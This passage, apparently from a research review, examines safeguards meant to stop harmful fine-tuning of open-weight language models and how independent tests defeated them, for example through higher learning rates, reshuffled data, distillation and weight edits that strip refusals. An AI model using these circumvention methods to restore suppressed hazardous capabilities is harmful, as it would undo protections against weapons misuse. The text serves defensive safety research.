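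High curvature makes it easier for large steps to eject the weights from a trap, but it also makes those steps more likely to destroy useful abilities.

### Resetting some of the weights

Training can unintentionally leave a network in a state from which it learns badly. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained a ResNet-18 on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the full dataset. It reached about 74% accuracy on new images, compared with about 78% for a network trained on the full dataset from random weights. The first network still fitted its training data well, so the earlier training had harmed its generalization but not its ability to reduce the training loss.

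Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies all the weights by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise. In a network of ReLUs without bias terms, multiplying the weights of three layers by 0.6 multiplies the outputs by 0.6³, or 0.216. The network still predicts the same class but with much less confidence, so new data produces larger gradients. Shrink and perturb closed most of the gap while preserving much of the benefit of the earlier training.

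Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, studied a more severe problem. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two ImageNet classes apart. Accuracy dropped from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. Many units had become inactive and the weights had grown large. Continually resetting a very small number of the least useful units kept the network able to learn over thousands of tasks. Shrink and perturb also helped.

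Later work suggests resets help most when training lacks other safeguards against overfitting. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues trained more than 15,000 image classifiers for *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022). Resets improved accuracy on new images when used alone, but added little to carefully tuned data augmentation and weight decay unless some of the training labels were wrong. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024) proposed *DASH*, a more selective method that shrinks weights more when they point away from the direction that reduces the loss.

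These results show that modest changes to the weights can restore a network's ability to learn. They are weaker evidence about a trapped language model, because the networks were small and the main aim was good performance on the current data. Someone resetting a language model would need to preserve skills that took trillions of tokens to learn, and too much random noise would destroy them.

How much ability a model loses in a reset depends on how widely the trap is spread across its weights. If the trap relies on a few units or one layer, resetting those removes the trap, and the model loses only what they contributed to ordinary tasks. If the trap relies on nearly all the weights, a reset large enough to remove it may leave little of the pre-trained model. A developer would therefore want to spread a trap through the same weights that carry the model's useful abilities.

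### The most a trap can achieve

An attacker can always train a new model from random weights, so a trap can at most remove the head start that the released weights provide. The attacker needs no more resources than the least demanding of four options: escaping the trap, training from scratch, distilling the released model, or starting from another model.

Fine-tuning a language model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.5 million times as much computation as fine-tuning a model of that size on ten million tokens. If training from scratch were the only alternative, a perfect trap would multiply the computation needed by that much.

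Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing one, lowers the upper limit on an attacker's costs. The new network can acquire the released model's ordinary abilities without inheriting its position in the loss landscape. If this took 100 billion tokens, it would cost about 10,000 times as much as the fine-tuning run above, rather than 1.5 million times, excluding the cost of running the original model. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford distillation from their threat model.

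Distilling a model does not automatically recover a capability that was suppressed in it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suppressed a capability in a model and then distilled that model into a randomly initialized one. The new model learned the visible behaviour but not most of the suppressed capability, which made relearning slower. They also tested a version that needs less computation and starts from a shrunken, noisy copy of the original weights. On small language and arithmetic tasks, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. An attacker who used distillation to get around a trap would gain a capable, trainable model but would still have to teach it the harmful capability.

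Access to other models can put a much lower limit on how much compute a trap forces an attacker to use. If another developer has released a similarly capable model without a trap, the attacker can fine-tune that one with the usual amount of compute.

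## What happened when safeguards were built as traps?

Several groups have built safeguards meant to trap a model, and in their own tests harmful fine-tuning often failed for hundreds or thousands of steps. Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. The papers behind four prominent safeguards do not measure a barrier in the harmful loss. Where a paper claims a trap, the evidence is that training runs failed. The results fit better with a plateau that training eventually leaves, or with damage that makes the fine-tuned model useless, than with a trap.

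### Simulating the attack in advance

Most of these safeguards follow a recipe that Henderson and colleagues introduced with their self-destructing models. The developer repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. Measure the copy's harmful loss on other harmful examples.
3. Discard the copy and adjust the original weights so that the same run would end with a higher harmful loss, while keeping the benign loss low.

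If F(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated run from θ, the developer minimizes

L_benign(θ) − average of L_harmful(F(θ))

This reverses a technique called meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a few training steps are enough to learn a new task.

Adjusting the weights is difficult because F(θ) depends on θ through every simulated step. With a single weight and one step at learning rate α, F(θ) = θ − αL′(θ), and the slope the developer needs is

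L′(F(θ)) × (1 − αL″(θ))

The second factor measures how changing the starting weight changes the simulated run. Computing it for a large model takes a lot of compute, so two later safeguards, SOPHON and TAR, replace it with 1. This approximation treats the run as adding a fixed displacement to the starting weight and leaves out the curvature there, which helps determine whether that point is a local minimum. Their training may still find weights that resist fine-tuning, but it does not directly search for a local minimum.

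Henderson and colleagues tested the recipe on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They wanted it to keep identifying professions from short biographies but not to learn to identify gender. To attack the protected model, they tried 50 fine-tuning settings and repeated the whole search six times. At every dataset size, the model learned the blocked task only about as well as a network with random weights. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during the protective training was enough, although the attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which strips information from a model without simulating any fine-tuning, made no apparent difference.

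Matching the performance of a network with random weights shows that the protected model gave the attacker no advantage over starting from scratch. It doesn't show that training was stuck, because a network with random weights is not trapped. The protected model may have lacked useful features instead. Henderson and colleagues offered the idea of a local minimum or saddle point only as an intuition, and they conceded that an attacker could escape it by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of the pre-training.

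### SOPHON's image classifiers

Deng and colleagues made a stronger claim, that SOPHON leaves a model in a "hard-to-escape local optimum" on the restricted data. Their objective also has two parts:

minimize −(restricted loss after simulated fine-tuning) + μ × (loss on the original task)

μ sets the balance between the two parts, and SOPHON alternates between them for 800 rounds. In each round it simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning with Adam, using randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes and sometimes a reset last layer. One update then worsens the final results of the simulated runs, and another restores performance on the original task.

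Training can become unstable when it raises a loss instead of lowering it. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. This loss has no upper limit, and its slope with respect to the network's raw score for that class has size 1 − p, so the updates grow as the network gets worse. When Deng and colleagues tried to raise it, the loss jumped abruptly or turned into invalid numbers. They instead lowered −ln(1 − p), which also pushes p towards zero but has a slope of size p, so the updates shrink as p falls.

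| Probability of the correct class | Size of slope, −ln p | Size of slope, −ln(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

They also designed a loss that pushes the network towards giving every class the same probability, and its slope also vanishes when the probabilities are equal. They used the two losses more than 200 times without instability.

These losses stabilize the developer's training, but they do not directly flatten the attacker's loss. An attacker still minimizes −ln p, which is steepest where p is small. If fine-tuning stalls, it must be because the scores respond too weakly to changes in the weights or because the gradients from different examples cancel.

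In the main test, Deng and colleagues pre-trained CAFormer, an image classifier with 54 million weights, on ten easily distinguished kinds of photograph. They then tried to stop it from learning CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Passes through the data | Trained from scratch | Unprotected, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1% | 42.8% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 78.5% | 10.5% |
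| 10 | 60.6% | 82.4% | 13.0% |
| 20 | 62.7% | 84.8% | 15.2% |

Protection lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. Resetting the last layer did not help the attacker within 20 passes. Accuracy reached 13.3% when the attacker then trained all layers and 10.4% when the attacker trained only the new one. Deng and colleagues did not reset any other layers, so the test gives little evidence about larger resets. Results were similar on four other architectures, where accuracy reached at most 18.0%.

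### Local optimum or long plateau?

The best evidence against a local optimum comes from Deng and colleagues' own tests of other optimizers. They extended the runs for the three optimizers that adapt the step size to each weight.

| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 passes | SOPHON, 20 passes | SOPHON, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 10.6% | not reported |
| Nesterov momentum | 62.6% | 10.4% | not reported |
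| Adagrad | 64.2% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adadelta and Adam, the protected model ended 12 to 14 percentage points above a network trained from scratch, but below the 87% to 90% the unprotected model reached. Deng and colleagues count this as a partial success for the attacker. They say it took about ten times as much effort as training from scratch, or 40 to 50 passes instead of three or four. But the networks trained from scratch had levelled off at about 64%, so the additional passes also produced a better classifier.

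Adaptive optimizers such as Adam speed up training on a plateau but have no special means of crossing a barrier. With Adam, accuracy stayed at 10% for ten passes, then rose to 23% after 15 passes and 50% after 20. This pattern is typical of a plateau or the area near a saddle point, but it does not rule out a local minimum, because Adam's steps may have been large enough to jump a low, narrow barrier.

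SOPHON also seems to have slowed the fine-tuning of its image generator rather than stopped it. The generator's loss on the restricted data, photographs of faces, fell from 0.913 after one pass to 0.705 after 20. A generator trained from scratch reached 0.479.

The unprotected classifier could also stall. At a learning rate of 0.01, both it and the protected classifier stayed at exactly 10.0% accuracy, which is chance level, for ten passes. After 20 passes, the two averaged 41.9% and 39.2%, with very large differences between runs. The unprotected model had no trap built in, so ten passes at chance level are not enough to show that a model is trapped.

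When training stalled, the protected networks were probably giving the same answer for every image. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the protected model scored 19.6% after every reported pass, and on handwritten digits it scored 11.3% for most of the run. These figures match the share of the digit 1, the most common digit, in each test set. The networks would give a single answer if the last layer received almost identical features for every image. That layer could then learn only how common each class is, after which the errors on different classes would cancel in its gradient. A newly reset last layer would receive the same features, which would explain why resetting it did not help. This explanation is a conjecture, because Deng and colleagues did not report the features.

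It also can't explain every failure. At low learning rates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 1%, far below chance. A network that is wrong so reliably must still be able to tell the classes apart. Henderson and colleagues had recognized that raising the loss might just swap the labels, so they added a correction to their simulated runs to prevent it.

Deng and colleagues could have tested for a barrier by recording the restricted loss throughout a successful Adam run. If the loss over the whole dataset never rose above its starting value, either at the steps or between them, there was no barrier on that route. The gradient and the lowest curvature at the released weights would help distinguish a minimum from a saddle point. They reported neither, and inferred from the failed runs that the weights were at a local optimum.

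### TAR and the choice of loss

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the recipe to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights. Their method, TAR, begins with an ordinary safeguard. To suppress hazardous knowledge, for instance, they train the model so that hazardous text produces random internal activations. They then run 750 rounds of simulated fine-tuning, each 64 steps long, and minimize

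λ₁ × (tamper-resistance loss after simulated fine-tuning) + λ₂ × (retain loss)

The retain loss combines the usual loss on benign text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. The method saves computation by treating points along one 64-step run as the ends of several shorter runs.

The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's cross-entropy with the sign reversed. Tamirisa and colleagues found that it worked badly, even with a cap to prevent divergence. The attacker's loss was very high for the first few simulated steps, but the attacker soon recovered. They had more success maximizing the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when every possible next token has the same probability. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy is ln 128,256, or about 11.76, and the attacker's cross-entropy at that point would be the same.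 By the end of training with this loss, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point in its run. They describe their aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value, not just raising its starting point, which amounts to creating a plateau.

The test of hazardous knowledge was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related subjects, where guessing gives 25%. The scores after fine-tuning are averages over 24 to 26 different attacks of 500 steps each.

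| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before fine-tuning | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after fine-tuning | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best of four other methods, after fine-tuning | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge, no safeguard | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

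TAR resisted fine-tuning far better than the alternatives but lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 percentage points on average. The earlier methods worked poorly when adapted to a model of this size. SOPHON left general knowledge near chance level, and Henderson and colleagues' method let biosecurity knowledge recover to 50.6%.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4%) than against the ordinary model (14.7%). The conversation quality score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

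### A plateau with a limited length

Tamirisa and colleagues came closer than Deng and colleagues to measuring the landscape, because they plotted the harmful loss during fine-tuning. In one 1,000-step run, the loss levelled off after about 200 steps and never fell below 7. With an ordinary unlearning method, which trains a model to suppress particular knowledge, the attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to reduce the loss to the level at which the knowledge returns. A loss of about 7 is roughly what one would expect from a model that has learned only how common each token is.

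The plateau lasted longer when the simulated runs were longer, in a comparison of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. This is easier to explain as a delay created by the simulation than as a local minimum behind a high barrier. After Qi and colleagues reported that TAR's resistance varied with the order of the training data, Tamirisa and colleagues found a bug that had made their tests reuse data orders from the safeguard's training. After they fixed the bug, the plateau still held for 500 steps in five repeated runs, but the results varied after that.

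Resistance also depended on which attacks the developers had simulated. An earlier version had not covered one kind of fine-tuning, which brought biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7%. When the developers added it to the simulations, accuracy after that fine-tuning fell to 29.7%. Developers can repair a weakness this way once they know about it.

Some of the apparent resistance may be damage to the model, since a score near chance could come from a model that no longer works well at anything. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low, fine-tuning also left general knowledge low. A version without the initial safeguard scored 47.3% on biosecurity before the attacks and 35.5% afterwards, so fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge reduced it on average.

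They consider this acceptable because the attacker has to preserve the model's other abilities. But it could also hurt ordinary users whose data happens to include some hazardous text. The problem did not appear with clean data. Fine-tuning on economics raised economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

### Looking for flat ground

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replaced the simulated run with a single worst-case step. They start from an unlearning method called NPO, which minimizes a forget loss that is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge. They then require the forget loss to stay low after any change δ to the weights of length at most ρ:

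minimize over θ: [max over δ of L_forget(θ + δ)] + λ L_retain(θ)

For small ρ, the worst change follows the gradient, so the first term is approximately

L_forget(θ) + ρ × (length of its gradient)

Sharpness-aware minimization favours weights where the forget loss is low and flat. An attacker who relearns by simply reversing the forget loss then starts with a small gradient and makes slow progress.

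They tested it on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, and measured how much biosecurity knowledge returned. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy on WMDP, where a lower score is better for the developer.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
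| NPO with random changes to the weights | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with worst-case changes | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |

Sharpness-aware minimization slowed relearning, but 60 examples still brought back most of the knowledge. General knowledge was 42%, compared with 44% for NPO alone. The version trained with worst-case changes resisted relearning better than the one trained with random changes. A ρ of 0.001 gave little protection, and a ρ of 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

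Fan and colleagues plotted the ordinary prediction loss on the unwanted data along two random directions. The loss changed sharply around the model trained with NPO alone and much more gradually around the flatter versions. This flatness is not a barrier to fine-tuning, because the unlearned model already has high loss, and widening the high-loss region around it lengthens the descent without adding any higher loss to cross. We can also learn very little from two random directions about the slope that fine-tuning would follow.

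### Making harmful training destructive

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, turned the damage into the goal. Their safeguard, SEAM, tries to make the gradients of the harmful and benign losses point in opposite directions. A gradient step on harmful data with learning rate η changes the benign loss by approximately

−η × |g_harmful| × |g_benign| × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradients. If they point in opposing directions, the cosine is negative and the benign loss rises. For example, with η = 0.01, gradients of length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, each step raises the benign loss by 0.005. If this continued for 250 steps, the loss would rise by 1.25, which would cut the model's typical probability for the correct token by about 70%.

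SEAM adds two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful data, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more along the way. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because the gradients oppose each other, a step on benign data also tends to raise the harmful loss, so ordinary fine-tuning should not weaken the safeguard at first.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps and repeated this 20 times at each learning rate. They measured harmfulness as the average score from an automatic classifier, and ability as the average accuracy on four standard tests. The protected model scored about 51% on those tests before this fine-tuning.

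| Learning rate | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, unprotected | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

At the three lower rates, the model lost some ability but still refused. At the two highest, it collapsed, and its answers became long strings of common words such as "the", "to" and "and". When Wang and colleagues removed the term that opposes the gradients, the attacks left the model's ability largely intact, so this term caused the collapse.

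In the tests of SEAM, a model counted as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10% while its ability stayed above 30%. No attack in the main series of fine-tuning tests on Llama-2-7B met that standard, but two runs on other models did. Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5% harmfulness with 40.4% ability, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6% with 35.5%. Both were still far less harmful than their unprotected versions, which reached about 78% harmfulness. SEAM also lowered the larger model's ability by about six percentage points before any attack.

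Wang and colleagues could not repair a collapsed model. They trained it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, using benign, harmful or mixed data, and the largest gain in ability was from 24.5% to 25.8%. The attack may have destroyed what the model learned in pre-training rather than trapped it. In that case, 10,000 examples would be too few to restore what was lost, just as they would be too few to teach a network with random weights. The attacker can also return to the copy they downloaded, so a collapse wastes only one training run.

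For the same reason, a collapse is weak evidence about the harmful loss landscape. SEAM needs the benign loss to rise during harmful fine-tuning, but it doesn't need the harmful loss to stop falling. An attacker would need a path that ends with both losses low. Wang and colleagues did not search for such a path with the methods used to connect trained networks. They did try fine-tuning that also worked to undo the opposition between the gradients. They attributed its failure to a "gradient-trap basin" that is hard to leave, but they inferred the basin from that failure.

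To compare gradient directions, the researchers projected gradients from 100 harmful and 100 benign batches onto two dimensions. In the protected model, the two groups pointed in opposing directions. The researchers left out the dimension in which the gradients varied most because it separated the groups even in unprotected models. The angle between the groups in those two dimensions may differ greatly from the angle in the full space, and it describes the gradients only at the released weights, not later in the fine-tuning run.

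An attack that does not use gradient descent can avoid this mechanism. Wang and colleagues tested a known method that removes refusal by editing the weights directly. It succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the unprotected model. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%, but that protection came from changing how the model represents refusal, not from the opposing gradients.

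## Did the traps hold under independent tests?

Independent tests found that safeguards built as traps can delay harmful fine-tuning but do not stop it. TAR, for example, resisted fine-tuning for 510 training steps when the steps were very small, but with larger steps the suppressed knowledge came back after 66 to 126. Models that were never trained on the hazardous material resisted longer in some tests, but how much longer depends heavily on how resistance is measured.

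### Small changes in the test

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model to respond to harmful requests with internal activations that resemble random noise. The researchers tested the weights that each method's developers had released, mostly with the kinds of fine-tuning that the method was supposed to resist.

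RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But their code presented the examples in the same order every time, so repeating a run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each test five times. At two learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

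Qi and colleagues found the same problem with TAR. In the original tests, two of three fine-tuning runs had left biosecurity accuracy at chance level, and the third had raised it to about 45%. When they repeated each run five times, the highest accuracy was above 60% in all three cases. An attacker needs only one success, and if a single run has a 30% chance of succeeding, five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one. The bug that Tamirisa and colleagues later fixed may explain part of the difference.

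Averages can hide the same weakness. TAR's developers had found one kind of fine-tuning that overcame the defense, but it made up only two of their 28 tests. If 26 tests end at 28% accuracy and two end at 60%, the average is about 30%.

An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biosecurity test, which is chance level. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A corrected version no longer had this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It solved 4.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

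### Why some runs against TAR failed

Qi and colleagues also plotted the harmful loss during fine-tuning. In the runs that TAR resisted, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that these steps changed the weights enough to break the model. With a different learning-rate schedule, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

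This is strong evidence against a closed basin around TAR's released weights, at least as far as measurements at each step can show. The large gradients also mean that the loss was not flat at the released weights. The plateau that Tamirisa and colleagues observed may therefore have been partly a region the model reached through very large first steps of fine-tuning, rather than the region around the released weights.

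### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to make tests of different safeguards comparable. They repeat Casper and colleagues' observation that developers often report safeguards resisting thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best safeguards last only several hundred when other researchers test them.

The main test covered 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added safeguards. Each model went through nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless training data, six used harmful data, and one disturbed the model's internal representations without changing its weights. An automatic search tried 40 settings for each pair of model and method.

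Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that were specific and convincing as well as compliant. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could pick models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability. In one such case, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

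All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. TAR lowered the highest score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, one of the few improvements from any safeguard. But TAR also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Since the harmfulness score depends partly on the quality of the answers, some of the improvement may reflect a less capable model.

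Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven safeguards to each of three models. None withstood the full set of tests while preserving the model's abilities. Some did much better against weaker fine-tuning, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. In that test, a tuned version of a safeguard called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of the two safeguards they tuned. Such a safeguard could still help a user whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples.

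Size did not protect models either. In preliminary tests, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

These results show that the models were not permanently trapped, but they don't show whether training had to cross a barrier. The search changed many settings at once, so a successful run may have followed a downhill path or jumped out of a shallow trap.

### The relearning comparison

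A comparison by Rosati and colleagues in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* is more informative because it varies the learning rate and keeps most other settings fixed. They took published models in which nine earlier methods had suppressed hazardous knowledge, fine-tuned them on 1,020 questions from the biosecurity part of WMDP, and tested them on another 255. Each run stopped when test accuracy passed 60%, when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or after 510 steps.

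The table shows the average number of steps over three runs for most methods. The learning rates are multiples of the lowest one. Numbers in brackets are final accuracies that averaged less than 60%. The suppression methods and the unprotected model use Llama-3.1-8B, while the model in the last row has a different design.

| Model | Accuracy at start | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
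|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with worst-case changes | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 90 | 70 | 50 |
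| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pre-training data | 40.8% | not reported | not reported | not reported | 510 (47.6%) | 126 |

Every earlier suppression method failed at one or more of the rates, including the two that the table leaves out. Only the researchers' own method, SpecDef, which raises the curvature, kept accuracy low at every rate.

TAR looks like a trap at the lowest learning rate, where accuracy rose by less than two percentage points in 510 steps. At higher rates, it lasted only about three to seven times as many steps as the unprotected model. GradDiff, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate an attacker's fine-tuning, lasted about as long as TAR at most of these rates. The flatter version of NPO, which Fan and colleagues designed to resist relearning, lasted only slightly longer than ordinary NPO at most rates.

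### Slow descent or a closed basin?

A trap that holds at a low learning rate and fails at a higher one could be a sharp minimum, which large steps can jump out of. The path out could also be a long descent that small steps don't finish in time. The number of steps needed to escape would differ between the two cases.

Weights in a sharp minimum stay there if the learning rate is below the minimum's stability limit, but leave within a few steps if the rate is well above it. On a long descent, doubling the learning rate should roughly halve the number of steps needed. Rosati and colleagues used AdamW, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on gradient size, so multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough measure of how far the weights could travel.

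For TAR, this product is almost constant over three of the rates:

- 126 steps at 5 times the lowest rate: 630
- 76 steps at 8 times: 608
- 66 steps at 10 times: 660

At the lowest rate, the run ended after 510 steps, before covering the same distance. The pattern fits a slow descent much better than a jump out of a sharp minimum. At 30 times the lowest rate, the number of steps no longer fell, possibly because very large steps are less efficient.

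The rule probably underestimates how long TAR would last at the lowest rate. It predicts that RMU would need about 200 steps there, but RMU had reached only 55.8% after 510. TAR's accuracy had also barely moved after the run had covered about 80% of the expected distance, so for the rule to hold, accuracy would have to rise late and quickly, as at the end of a plateau. Continuing the run past 510 steps would test this.

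At the lowest rate, models trained with the other methods (RMU, RepNoise, GradDiff and both versions of NPO) had gained between 14 and 30 percentage points by the time the runs stopped. They were already moving toward the target, so they were not trapped in a closed basin.

One result fits slow descent less well. In a separate test with harmful requests, the unprotected model gave harmful answers more than 60% of the time after 293 steps at the lowest learning rate. The model with RepNoise did so only 9.8% of the time after 2,597 steps at that rate, but passed 60% after 216 steps at five times the rate. The weights could have moved more than twice as far in the failed run as in the successful one. A narrow minimum could explain this, but Rosati and colleagues suggest that RepNoise lowers the curvature, which makes a narrow minimum less likely. Another possibility is a very flat region, where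 the smallest steps mostly follow noise or are lost to rounding.

As with SOPHON, recording the harmful loss at and between the steps would help settle the question. *TamperTest*, a more recent testing framework, partly meets this need by tracking safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous topics, which was about 8% of the total. The models performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

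The filtered models were then fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the hazardous topics, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best suppression methods in the study. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available.

Fine-tuning on harmless data most clearly distinguishes missing knowledge from blocked knowledge. Qi and colleagues argue that such data should not bring back a capability that is truly gone, but it largely restored what both TAR and RepNoise had suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same, while circuit breaking, a suppression method, quickly became ineffective.

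Keeping harmful knowledge out of a model has an advantage that doesn't depend on the shape of the loss landscape. If a model has learned the facts but can't use them, fine-tuning on a few examples may make all of them available again, whereas a model that never learned them has to get them from the fine-tuning data. But an attacker can also supply facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use hazardous information from a document included there.

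### How much longer does missing knowledge last?

In the relearning comparison, the filtered model took 126 steps to reach the target at the highest learning rate, compared with 66 for TAR. At a third of that rate, it did not reach the target in 510 steps, while TAR again took 66. The base models differ too much for a reliable comparison, although these results seem to favour filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained their base model on 550 billion tokens, less than 4% of the amount used for Llama 3.1 8B, and stopped once the unfiltered version reached about 50% on the biosecurity test. Even that unfiltered version learned almost nothing at the three lowest learning rates. The table has no row for it, so we can't separate the effect of filtering from that of using a different base model.

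The two tests of filtering also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers and tested with questions chosen to be hard to guess, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions in the same format as the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so the filtered model's starting score of 40.8% may not reflect any knowledge of the subject. Part of its later improvement may also have come from learning how to guess.

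A fairer test compares filtering and suppression in models that are otherwise the same. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) did this for medical knowledge in models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using RMU as the suppression method. At the largest size, undoing document filtering took only about 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing the removal of individual tokens from the training text took 13 times as many as RMU. The RMU models' loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, whereas the filtered models' loss fell more gradually. The gap between filtering and RMU widened as the models grew.

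In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered and unfiltered versions of the Deep Ignorance models. They fine-tuned both on biosecurity questions for 293 steps. They also tested versions whose weights they had rescaled, which changed how fast training proceeded but not what the model computed.

| Model | Steps to 60% on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions at the end |
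|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to train faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train more slowly | 225 | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's advantage on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model, which still contained all its knowledge, slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once one accounts for how the weights represent the function.

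That conclusion goes further than these results support. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the faster filtered model was still six percentage points behind the unfiltered one, though three runs per model leave considerable uncertainty. Only the filtered model had been sped up, and isolating the effect of missing knowledge would require giving both models their fastest scaling. Training for 293 steps on test-style questions also provides little evidence of how the models would differ during 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The experiment does show that the number of steps depends on both how much the model has to learn and how quickly its weights train.

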